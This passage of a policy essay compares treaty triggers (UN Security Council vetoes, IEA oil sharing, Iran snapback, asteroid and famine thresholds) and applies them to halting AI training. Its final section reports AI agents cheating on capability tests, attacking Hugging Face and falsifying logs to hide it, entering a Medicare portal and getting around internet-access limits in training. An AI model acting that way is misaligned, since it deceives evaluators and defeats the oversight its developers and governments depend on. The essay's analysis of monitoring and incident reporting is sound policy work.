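The argument that Iraq could be invaded without a further Council decision had some basis in the text, because the Council had undertaken only to "consider" a further breach, when members could have insisted on "decide". But the ceasefire terms were the Council's own, so it was the natural body to judge whether Iraq had broken them. If any member could make that judgement, the decision would pass from fifteen governments to whichever one most wanted to act. Several members had also said, on the day they voted for the text, that they did not regard it as a trigger. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, called the war illegal in 2004. The invaders never found the weapons stockpiles they had cited as the reason for it.

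France's threat does not appear in the lists of vetoes because the sponsors withdrew the draft. A French vote against it would have counted as a veto only if nine members had voted in favour, under the definition in the UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015). *The Veto*, by the independent research group Security Council Report, notes that states often drop drafts because of such threats and that the practice is hard to document. Counts of vetoes therefore understate how often the veto power decides the outcome.

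Stretching an old resolution also makes new ones harder to pass. In March 2011 Russia and China abstained when the Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and the NATO air campaign ended with the overthrow of the government. Russia cast its first veto on Syria that October and was still citing Libya fifteen years later.

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran effectively blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, and the Gulf states asked the Security Council for authority to use force. Bahrain circulated six versions of the draft and removed the references to Chapter VII, but Russia and China vetoed it on 7 April. In the debate that followed, transcribed in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026), Russia's representative said that vague criteria for using force had led to "monstrous consequences" in Libya, and he credited the veto with helping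 to bring about the ceasefire announced shortly afterwards. But PBS NewsHour's *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* (2026) reported that the vote took place hours before a deadline President Trump had set for Iran to open the strait, and that deadline seems a likelier reason for the ceasefire's timing.

Fear of another Libya is a reasonable ground for opposing a loosely worded authorisation. It doesn't explain the five vetoes on aid to Syria, because nobody could have read approval for food convoys as permission to start a war.

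### Who gains when nothing passes

When a veto blocks a new Security Council decision, the result depends on how the Council wrote the earlier one. The sanctions it imposed on Iraq in 1990 had no end date, so Britain and the United States could keep them in place through the 1990s by refusing to agree when other members wanted to ease or lift them.

When a measure has to be renewed, one state's veto ends it. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea. The panel closed after 14 years, but the sanctions, which have no expiry date, stayed in force. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a similar renewal for Iran, where members also disagree about whether a "snapback" clause has restored the sanctions (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). The following month Russia vetoed the renewal of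 the 35-year-old peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara. The mission is now closing, although Russia had proposed extending its existing mandate and objected only to the political terms that the United States had added.

### The case for great-power consent

Defenders of the veto argue that it keeps powerful states in the institution, and they cite the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. The United States never joined the League, and Japan, Germany and Italy left in the 1930s, so it had few powerful states to enforce its decisions. All five permanent members of the Security Council, which hold the veto, are still in the UN. When smaller countries attacked the veto at the San Francisco conference of 1945, Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, ripped up a copy of the Charter and told them that defeating the veto would mean tearing up the Charter too.

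Defenders also argue that the veto prevents the UN from ordering a war it could not survive. If the eleven votes of February 2022 had been enough to authorise force against Russia, governments would either have ignored the authorisation, making the Council look powerless, or fought a state with thousands of nuclear weapons.

This second argument is strong for force against a great power, and perhaps for sanctions on one, but it doesn't justify vetoing an investigation of chlorine attacks in Syria or a finding that an invasion is an act of aggression. Most vetoes protect friends of the state that casts them, not the state itself. The United States, which most often uses the veto on behalf of Israel, blocked six drafts under the Council's item on the Palestinian question between October 2023 and September 2025. Britain and France have not cast a veto since December 1989, when they joined the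 United States in blocking condemnation of the American invasion of Panama. They have stayed in the UN without using the power, though they could usually rely on an American veto when their interests were the same.

The argument from membership is harder to judge, because nobody has offered the great powers a Council with a narrower veto. They might accept a veto that covered only sanctions and force and left the finding to an ordinary majority. A permanent member would probably object that a finding creates pressure for the measures that follow. Fear of that pressure kept American officials from saying "genocide" about Rwanda in 1994.

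### Attempts to limit the veto

Amending the Charter requires ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so each of the five can block any amendment that removes its veto. Reformers have therefore mostly asked the five to limit their use of the veto. France and Mexico proposed in 2014 that the five voluntarily give it up in cases of mass atrocity. By January 2020, 120 states supported a code of conduct with a similar aim, but Britain and France were the only permanent members among them.

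Governments did adopt one reform, General Assembly resolution 76/262 of April 2022, which Liechtenstein led. The Assembly must now meet within ten working days of any veto to debate it. The debate cannot override the veto, and the Assembly's president said in October 2026 that it "cannot substitute" for Council action, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). Permanent members do attend to explain their vetoes, as Russia and China did over Hormuz.

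India's ambassador argued that the resolution has not deterred anybody, according to News India Times' *India Demands Text-Based UNSC Reform at IGN Debates, Rejecting "Piecemeal" Veto Fixes*. He counted 18 vetoes between April 2022 and 2024, compared with four in the two years before. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library lists 15 vetoed drafts from the resolution's adoption to the end of 2024 and five in the previous two years. That is a smaller rise, but the yearly rate still more than doubled. Many of the later vetoes concerned the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, so we can't tell from these figures whether there would have been more without the debates.

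Governments that dislike the present arrangement also disagree about what should replace it. India, which wants a permanent seat, says every permanent member of an enlarged Security Council should have the veto for as long as the veto exists. Pakistan wants the veto abolished or severely restricted and opposes any new permanent members, according to Geo News' *'Institutional paralysis': Pakistan urges abolition or curbs on UNSC veto power* (2026).

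The Assembly could use its own powers more often. Gaston argues in *Beyond the Veto*, a post for the United Nations University, that it can preserve monitoring work like that of the Western Sahara mission after a veto. When Britain and France vetoed draft resolutions on the Suez crisis in October 1956, the Assembly met in emergency session and set up the UN's first armed peacekeeping force. It could do so because Egypt agreed to host the troops. The Assembly can't send peacekeepers to a country that refuses them, and it can't order states to apply sanctions.

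## Can a trigger be made automatic?

A veto in the Security Council is powerful because the Council can't act until a resolution passes. Negotiators can reverse that default, so that the consequence follows unless enough members vote to stop it. Oil-importing countries did this in a 1974 treaty on sharing oil, and the Security Council did it in 2015 for sanctions on Iran. Negotiators can also write a number into the rule, as the tuna commission did with its catch formula. Astronomers use a numerical threshold to decide when to warn governments about an asteroid, and famine analysts use three thresholds.

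### Sharing oil unless members object

In October 1973 Arab producers stopped selling oil to countries that supported Israel in its war with Egypt and Syria. A year later sixteen importing countries signed a treaty that set up the International Energy Agency (IEA), which is unrelated to the nuclear IAEA. The current text of the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, published on the Latvian legal site Likumi.lv, requires members to keep reserves equal to 90 days of net oil imports and to have a plan ready for cutting consumption.

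The main trigger is a loss of oil supply equal to 7 per cent of the members' combined consumption over a recent year. The loss can be one that has already happened or one that "can reasonably be expected". Each member must then cut its consumption by 7 per cent, and the members share the remaining oil. If the loss reaches 12 per cent, the cut rises to 10 per cent.

Suppose the group has two members, each of which imports and uses 100 barrels a day and holds the same reserves. An embargo cuts one member's imports by 20 barrels a day and doesn't affect the other's. The group has lost 20 of its 200 barrels, or 10 per cent, so the condition is met. Each member cuts its consumption to 93 barrels. Together they now need 186 barrels and import 180, so each takes 3 from its reserves and is entitled to 90 barrels of the imports. The unaffected member still imports 100, so it has to sell 10 barrels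 a day to the other at an ordinary market price.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Find that the loss has reached 7 per cent, or soon will | The IEA's Secretariat | None |
| Meet to check the data | Management Committee of senior officials | 48 hours |
| Report to the Governing Board | Management Committee | 48 hours |
| Meet to review the finding | Governing Board of ministers or their delegates | 48 hours |
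| Vote to block the measures, if members want to | Governing Board | 48 hours |
| Carry out the measures | Every member | 15 days |

The measures therefore start no more than 23 days after the finding, unless the Governing Board stops or delays them. Blocking them is hard because at least 23 of the 30 countries in the treaty's voting table have to agree. Each country has three basic votes, plus extra votes according to how much oil it uses, and blocking takes 68 of the 90 basic votes and 60 per cent of all the votes combined. Any eight countries can therefore keep the measures going. The United States has 45 of the 190 combined votes, too few to block the measures or keep them going on its own.

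The treaty ends an emergency in the same way. Once the Secretariat finds that the shortfall has dropped below the trigger level, the measures stop unless a similar majority votes to keep them.

All of this depends on the Secretariat making a finding. Scott, in the *Houston Journal of International Law*, described the Secretariat as about 125 international civil servants who work independently of their own governments. A member can ask the Secretariat for a finding and, if it doesn't make one within 72 hours, take the matter to the Governing Board. There a majority has to vote that the condition is met, so without the Secretariat's finding the default is again that nothing happens.

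### Half a century without sharing

The trigger was first tested in 1979. The Iranian revolution cut world crude production by about 7 per cent, and the price almost doubled in a year to nearly $40 a barrel, according to the World Economic Forum's *The 1973 energy crisis sparked the idea for establishing the IEA* (2022). But the treaty's trigger depends on its members' combined loss, which stayed below 7 per cent, partly because other producers pumped more.

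Two members did worse. A British minister told Parliament that both had temporary shortfalls above 7 per cent and coped without the sharing scheme (Hansard (1982)). The treaty also provides for sharing when a single member's consumption falls by more than 7 per cent, so the condition may well have been met for both. An IEA collection of documents lists a June 1980 letter from the agency's executive director to governments on the procedures for making a finding, presumably sent because somebody had found them unclear.

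The 1979 crisis also showed that the treaty measured the wrong thing. Its trigger depended on the quantity of oil, not its price, which panic buying had pushed up. Ministers responded by negotiating, and in December 1979 they set a target of 24.6 million barrels a day for the group's imports in 1985, down from an earlier 26 million, according to Scott.

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA SNUBS BUSH ON STRATEGIC OIL* (1990) said that the 7 per cent trigger had always seemed arbitrary and too loosely measured, and that Japan and Germany would probably refuse to share oil. IEA members have since preferred a simpler response, in which they agree to sell part of their reserves and each contributes in proportion to its consumption. IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists six of these releases, in 1991, 2005, 2011, twice in 2022 and in 2026.

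The treaty was written for events like the 2026 crisis. Within two weeks of the American and Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February, exports through the Strait of Hormuz had fallen below 10 per cent of their earlier level (IEA, 2026). By April, world oil production was 12.8 million barrels a day lower than in February, according to Frontier Africa Reports' *Global Oil Demand to Fall 420,000 Barrels in 2026, says IEA* (2026).

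IEA members use about 45 million of the roughly 104 million barrels of oil the world uses each day, so a 7 per cent loss would be a little over 3 million barrels a day. If they had lost oil in proportion to their use, they would have lost about 5.5 million barrels a day, or 12 per cent. Their real loss was probably smaller, because much of the Gulf's oil goes to China and India, which are not full members, and North America produces a lot of its own. Even so, the Secretariat would have had a good case in March that a 7 per cent loss could reasonably be expected, but it does not seem to have made that finding.

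Instead, the members unanimously agreed on 11 March to release 400 million barrels, their largest release ever (AFP's *IEA to launch largest-ever release of oil reserves*, 2026). They had released 325 million by 3 October (Hürriyet Daily News' *IEA*), an average of about 1.6 million barrels a day. Later that month they agreed to speed up the release of about 100 million barrels (Schuler's *IEA Moves to Accelerate Oil Reserve Releases as Hormuz Crisis Drags On*, 2026).

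The automatic procedure would hardly have been faster, since the members reached their agreement eleven days into the war. But its compulsory 7 per cent cut in demand would have saved roughly twice as much oil each day as the release supplied. Each government, however, would have had to ration oil to its own voters, and some would also have had to send oil abroad. Governments that can satisfy the public by releasing stored oil are unlikely to press the Secretariat for a finding.

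Sharing may also matter less than it did in 1974. Oil now trades on a world market, so a country that loses one supplier can buy from another if it pays enough. IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026) credits other suppliers, new routes and flexible refiners, as well as reserves, with preventing much worse effects on demand. The reserves exist largely because the treaty requires them, so although the trigger has never been used, the preparations for it made all six releases possible.

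### How snapback works

The Security Council used a reversed vote in Resolution 2231 of July 2015. The resolution endorsed a deal in which Iran limited its nuclear programme and the Council lifted its sanctions. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. The "snapback" clause dealt with that in three steps:

1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council that another is guilty of "significant non-performance".
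2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. If no such resolution passes, the old sanctions apply again.

A veto at the second step defeats the resolution that would have kept the sanctions on Iran lifted, so Britain or France could bring them back even if the other fourteen members disagreed. The clause was due to expire with the rest of Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025.

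The United States was the first to try to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran. It had left the nuclear deal in 2018 but gave notice in August 2020, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Security Council members objected, the Council's president took no action, and other governments continued to treat the sanctions as lifted. The rule that sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted did not help the United States, because nearly everyone denied that it was entitled to start the process.

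Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, gave notice on 28 August 2025. By the IAEA's count, Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. The deal allowed it 300 kilograms enriched to 3.67 per cent. The three governments offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but they were not satisfied with Iran's response.

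On 19 September the Council voted on a draft to keep the sanctions lifted. Four members supported it, nine opposed and two abstained. Russia and China then proposed delaying the deadline by six months, but that draft failed by the same margin on 26 September. The sanctions returned the next day, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. Both drafts would have failed even without vetoes, since neither came near the nine votes it needed.

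### Sanctions that some members say don't exist

Iran called the return of the sanctions void and recalled its ambassadors from the three European capitals. Russia argued that the Europeans had lost the right to invoke the clause by breaking the deal themselves, and China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal. Since 18 October 2025, all three have also argued that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule, ending the Council's involvement with Iran's nuclear programme. *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*, from the Iranian news agency Mehr News, quotes the Russian ambassador as saying that the old resolutions had never come back into force.

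The complaint about the Europeans has some merit, because in October 2023 they kept their own sanctions that the deal required them to lift, and a state that has broken a bargain has a weak claim to enforce it. But the clause doesn't make a notice depend on the sender's own compliance. If it did, an accused state could always respond with an accusation of its own. Russia and China also asked the Council for six more months, which would have been pointless if the notice had no effect, though they could reply that the request was only a precaution. No court has ruled on these arguments.

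Most Council members regard the sanctions as binding. The sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026). But they have been hard to enforce. The committee that should oversee them has no chair because its members can't agree on one. In March 2026 the Council had to vote, eleven to two, just to hold a meeting on the subject. In April Russia and China rejected all eight candidates for the committee's panel of experts, The National reported.

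The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026. A push to revive the UN's Iran sanctions committee followed the next day, but Russia and China opposed it (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). The veto that ended the panel's mandate came a week later. According to NDTV, France, Germany, Britain and the United States could set up a monitoring team outside the Council, as several governments did after Russia closed down the North Korean panel.

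The clause reversed the vote only on whether the sanctions would return. Choosing a chair, appointing experts and renewing their mandate still needed the usual agreement. Russia and China are also among the countries most able to sell arms to Iran, so an arms embargo they don't recognise is much weaker.

### The asteroid that crossed 1 per cent

Asteroid warnings show how a numerical trigger works when nobody has a reason to dispute it. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which links observatories around the world, notifies the UN's space office when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. A second group, in which space agencies plan how they might deflect an asteroid, starts work when the chance reaches 1 per cent for an object over 50 metres, according to IFLScience.

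A telescope in Chile spotted the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was between 40 and 100 metres across. NASA (2025) compared it with the 20-metre object that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013, damaging more than 7,200 buildings and injuring over 1,500 people. In late January the asteroid's chance of striking the Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1 per cent, and the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) sent its notice within days. The probability rose to 3.1 per cent in February, then fell to 0.004 per cent by 23 February (IAWN (2025)).

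Good calculations usually produce this rise and fall. Suppose early observations place the asteroid, on the day it passes, somewhere along a line a million kilometres long that crosses the Earth. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so if every point on the line is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1.3 per cent. Better observations then shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. If the Earth still lies on it, the chance rises to 3.2 per cent, though nothing about the asteroid has changed. Further observations nearly always shrink the line to a stretch that misses the Earth, and the probability drops to almost zero. The probability for the asteroid Apophis followed this pattern after its discovery in 2004, peaking at 2.7 per cent, as Scientific American pointed out before the same happened with 2024 YR4.

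If the calculations are right, about 99 of every 100 objects that cross the 1 per cent threshold will be false alarms. Governments can tolerate that because a notice places almost no burden on them. While the probability was still high, IAWN also decided to send another notice if it passed 10 per cent and an all-clear if it fell below 1 per cent, according to IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025). It sent the all-clear on 24 February.

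Nobody seriously disputed the data. Three centres, one at NASA and two in Europe, each calculated the odds of impact from observations that astronomers everywhere could check, and no government was responsible for the asteroid. It is unclear what would have happened if the odds had kept rising. The rules call for notices and planning, but they don't oblige any country to pay for a spacecraft, and they don't settle who would decide whether to launch one that might shift the point of impact from one country to another.

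### Counting a famine

Famine analysts also use fixed numerical thresholds, but they often have to collect their data during a war. UN agencies, governments and charities use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) to grade hunger from phase 1 to phase 5, which is famine. An area is in famine when it passes three thresholds. In August 2025 the IPC's Famine Review Committee, a group of independent experts, concluded that Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, had passed them.

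| Threshold | Level for famine | Evidence for Gaza Governorate |
|---|---|---|
| Food | At least 20 per cent of households have an extreme lack of it | Direct |
| Malnutrition | At least 30 per cent of young children are acutely malnourished by weight for height, or 15 per cent by arm circumference | Direct, from arm measurements |
| Deaths | At least 2 people in 10,000 die each day from hunger, or from hunger and disease together | Inferred |

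When data are missing, IPC analysts may classify a famine "with reasonable evidence" if they have direct evidence that an area has passed two of the three thresholds and judge from the other evidence that it has probably passed the third, according to FEWS NET (2025), the American government's famine-warning service. Without this rule, a war that stopped anyone from counting the dead would also prevent a finding of famine. The rule also makes the classification depend partly on expert judgement.

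Israel rejected the finding on 22 August, the day it appeared, and its foreign ministry said the IPC had "twisted its own rules". The main dispute was over the arm measurements. Health workers can wrap a tape around a child's arm in seconds, while measuring weight for height takes scales and a height board. The tape usually identifies fewer children as malnourished, so the IPC sets a lower threshold for it, 15 per cent. COGAT, the Israeli defence body that controls the entry of aid into Gaza, and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) listed the use of this threshold first among the report's flaws. Alex de Waal, who runs the World Peace Foundation and studies famine, told the BBC that the thresholds had not changed and that arm measurements are standard practice when other data are missing.

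De Waal seems to be right about the rules. Israel had a better argument that Gaza City had only narrowly passed the malnutrition threshold of 15 per cent. The IPC had put malnutrition there at 16.5 per cent in early July, close enough to the threshold that the choice of clinics and weeks could affect the result. The death threshold was even harder to assess. In an area of a million people, it means 200 deaths a day. Gaza's health ministry was recording far fewer deaths from malnutrition, and the committee had to judge how many went unrecorded. With hospitals wrecked and families burying their own dead, the true number was surely much higher than the count, but nobody could show by how much.

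In the most revealing case, the analysts placed North Gaza one phase below famine, while the committee thought that conditions there were similar to those in Gaza City or worse. The committee had too little data to classify North Gaza as in famine, so the area with perhaps the worst conditions did not get the worst rating. A party to a war can therefore hold down a classification by keeping surveyors out, without disputing any data, a problem astronomers did not face with the asteroid 2024 YR4.

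Even an undisputed finding would not have obliged anybody to act. The IPC supplies findings that governments and the UN can use to declare a famine, but it doesn't officially declare famines itself (Kekatos 2025, *Famine determined in parts of Gaza, 500,000 experiencing 'catastrophic' hunger*). The Gaza finding was only the fifth famine classification since the IPC began in 2004, according to CSIS's *Tracking Gaza's Descent into Famine*, and the IPC had warned as early as March 2024 that famine there was "imminent". The IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) called for a ceasefire and wrote that the "time for debate and hesitation has passed". The ceasefire came seven weeks later, after heavy US pressure, and in December the IPC found that no part of Gaza was still in famine.

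## How far do these precedents apply to AI?

The older regimes are a better model for telling other governments about an AI incident than for halting AI training. Foreign laboratories detected the ruthenium cloud of 2017 without Russia's help, but the company that built an AI model holds most of the evidence about it. A halt would also cost far more than a health warning or an asteroid notice. The closest equivalents to a halt, ICCAT's suspension clause and the IEA's compulsory cut in oil use, have never taken effect.

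### Who draws the comparison

*The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, an opinion article, names the IHR and the nuclear accident treaties as models. It argues that governments already have the legal tools and only need to agree how and when to use them. But reaching that agreement was usually the hard part in the older regimes.

A more official version comes from the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a group led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, with contributors from Alibaba and Tencent. It lists the IHR and the Early Notification Convention among its precedents and presents the WHO's system as a model of rapid response across borders. That description is generous, given how slowly the WHO has declared some emergencies. The group accepts that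 AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models", because AI's risks spread further and have less definite boundaries.

Nuclear comparisons are the most common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics point out that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that private companies build AI, that the technology changes faster than institutions do, and that governments don't agree about the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, because a failed nuclear plan shows what to avoid.

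The Baruch Plan of 1946 was an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international organisation. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance. A conditional AI treaty has the same problem, because a halt would freeze the ranking of countries on the day it started, with China in second place behind the United States. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, said that the United States leads in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

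Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) argues instead for a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science and leaves decisions to governments. Such a body could supply the evidence for a treaty, but somebody else would have to decide whether the treaty's trigger had been met.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and arms exports. All five apply from the start, so they offer little evidence about triggers, but two show how hidden activity can be discovered. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. If AI companies or governments hid a dangerous model, their own staff might well be the first to reveal it.

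Other writers want an agreement designed for AI emergencies. Truby's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* calls for a UN-backed framework with warning signs, crisis triggers, shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communication. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a meeting series for senior scientists called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, proposes that national AI safety authorities agree on incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans.

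### A treaty with a 40-hour limit

The obvious candidate for a tripwire's condition is a measure of what AI models can do. METR, an American non-profit that tests models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For example, a treaty could halt the training of more capable models once any model's time horizon passes 40 hours, a working week.

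In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how the cheating was scored, and did not consider any of these figures robust. The last column of the table assumes that time horizons double every four months, the rate Anthropic gave that month.

| Horizon | Does training halt? | When models reach 40 hours |
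|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | No | About 7 months after the test |
| 71 hours | Yes | About 3 months before it |
| Over 270 hours | Yes | At least 11 months before it |

One round of tests on one model therefore supports dates a year and a half apart.

A model's time horizon is lowest when cheated tasks count as failures and highest when they count as successes. A company that wants to keep training would argue for counting them as failures, and it would have a case, because a model that cheated has not shown that it can do the task. But under that rule, a model that cheats more often gets a shorter horizon and looks safer, even though the treaty is partly meant to prevent models that deceive their testers.

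Negotiators could agree on the scoring in advance, as ICCAT's members did when they chose the indices for their catch formula. They would still need a test that works at the treaty's 40-hour threshold, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. METR could measure a 16-hour threshold more reliably, but by May 2026 it had already put an Anthropic model at 16 hours or more. A treaty with that threshold would have begun with a halt, and governments that doubt the danger would not have signed it.

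A model's time horizon also measures its ability, not how well people can control it. A model that can work alone for a week might follow its users' instructions more reliably than a weaker one. A limit on each model's horizon doesn't cover what many copies can do together. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, according to VOA.

### A list of incidents in place of a number

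A condition can also be a list, like the WHO's short list of diseases that governments must report from the first case. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) borrows this idea for AI. Three kinds of event go straight to international coordination, even if no one has been harmed: a model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model's weights escaping, and a developer losing control of its model. The scheme sorts other events caused by AI using five tests, including severity and spread across borders.

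They tried the scheme on ten incidents. Five qualified for international coordination, two for an alert, and three for neither. The case they classed as loss of control, which they describe as strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent, qualified only for an alert, and they discarded an alleged plot to use ricin. Both results may be right on the facts, but the researchers applied a scheme they had designed themselves, so the exercise doesn't show whether American and Chinese officials would sort the ten cases the same way.

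Existing laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, the theft or escape of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. The European Union's AI Act also requires harm in nearly all cases. A developer may discover that its weights are gone but never learn how they were used, so the duty to report could be absent in a very serious case. Gomez and colleagues found one exception, a provision in SB 53 that covers a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls. This is probably the closest existing law comes to a loss-of-control trigger, though it requires the company only to report, not to stop.

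Judging incidents one at a time can also hide a pattern. European financial firms must add together computer failures that share a root cause, and Gomez and colleagues recommend the same for AI. Ten small break-ins by one company's AI agents would then count as one large incident. Gomez and colleagues also warn about harms that never stop. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 of its weekly users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger for this harm would be permanently active, like the polio emergency. They suggest basing the trigger on an abnormal change in the rate instead.

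### Eighty-four days

An OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The Australian government received a report on 10 September, 84 days later. By comparison, the WHO heard about the pneumonia in Wuhan within days.

Such a delay would require a lower threshold in the 40-hour treaty. The states in the flood-warning pact could subtract the rise they expected during the delay, but time horizons grow exponentially, so negotiators would have to divide the danger level by the expected growth. A horizon that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 1.6 in 84 days. If 40 hours is the danger level and news of a crossing takes 84 days to arrive, the treaty should trigger at about 25 hours.

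The Hugging Face attack became public sooner because the victim noticed it. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were the likely culprits. The agents also falsified logs to hide their actions, according to the Reuters report that VOA cites. Governments have hidden outbreaks and radioactive releases, but an AI system can falsify the records itself. A treaty on loss of control therefore can't rely only on records that the system can change.

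The official response so far has been to set reporting deadlines. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily. Developers have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. As with the WHO's 24-hour deadline, a slow investigation delays the report, because the deadlines run from when the developer learns of its model's involvement. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives companies less reason to stay silent.

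If a treaty linked incident reports to a halt, a company that expected to lose months of training would have more reason to classify an incident as minor, much as travel bans can discourage governments from reporting outbreaks. One remedy is to send ordinary incident reports to an office with no power to order a halt. The separate body that had that power would then depend more on its own tests.

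Outside detection is the weakest point of the comparison. Air samplers cannot show what a model can do. Governments may be able to see where companies train models, because training needs large numbers of advanced chips from a concentrated supply chain. In Hatz's review, Baker argues that checking an AI treaty could become about as hard as checking a nuclear one if inspectors concentrate on chips. Sastry and colleagues are more cautious, since chips give off no radiation and are harder to find than uranium. Both views concern whether a training run is taking place, but finding out whether the resulting model is dangerous requires access to it.

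Governments mostly lack that access. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reported that officials in simulated crises had to rely on whatever the developer chose to share. According to TIME, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, wants British officials to be able to make companies share information and restrict access to their models in an emergency.

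### When companies judge themselves

In the conditional treaty described by Scholefield and colleagues, AI safety institutes make the central judgement. So far, however, companies have made these determinations, as two decisions in 2026 show.

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into levels, of which "Critical" is the highest. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach that level in cybersecurity. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical, its first model with that rating, and two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers. It limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

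OpenAI deserves some credit. It took 25 days to move from a suspicion to a formal finding about its own product, which is quicker than most of the WHO's declarations, and the finding restricted what it could sell. Keeping Astra's hacking abilities from the public also stops criminals from using them about as well as a halt would. But it does nothing about a model that breaks into computers during the company's own tests, as happened at Hugging Face. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, tested the model, chose the consequence and earned money from the release.

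In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Miotti and Wasil had predicted in 2023 that competition would lead companies to abandon such commitments. Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, since a company that stops alone bears all the losses from stopping, and a rival may create the same danger anyway. Supporters of a treaty can fairly cite the episode as evidence for their case, because only governments can make every company stop at once.

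The institutes are not ready to take over. Chatham House's March 2026 research paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* calls them strong candidates for the role of trusted public authority because they already test models under agreements with the developers. The paper adds that they would need political legitimacy, secure funding and staff close to those in power. If the American and Chinese members both had to agree, either government could protect its own companies, as permanent members of the Security Council use their vetoes to protect their allies.

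To get around part of this problem, Chatham House proposes that each government pass laws that automatically give officials emergency powers under pre-defined conditions. Officials could then demand data and impose temporary restrictions, subject to courts and transparency rules. These laws could operate while an international body was still arguing, and would help governments act quickly after an international declaration. But a national trigger doesn't stop foreign companies, and a government that fears falling behind might set its trigger very high.

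### Paying for a halt, and ending it

Two AI companies briefly paused some training in 2026. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during a training run. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools.

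These pauses show that a halt is technically easy, since a company can save a partly trained model and continue later. They are weak evidence that a long halt would hold, because each company chose when, what and how long to pause, and none had to trust that a foreign rival was stopping too. OpenAI said it would end its September pause once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition that only OpenAI could judge.

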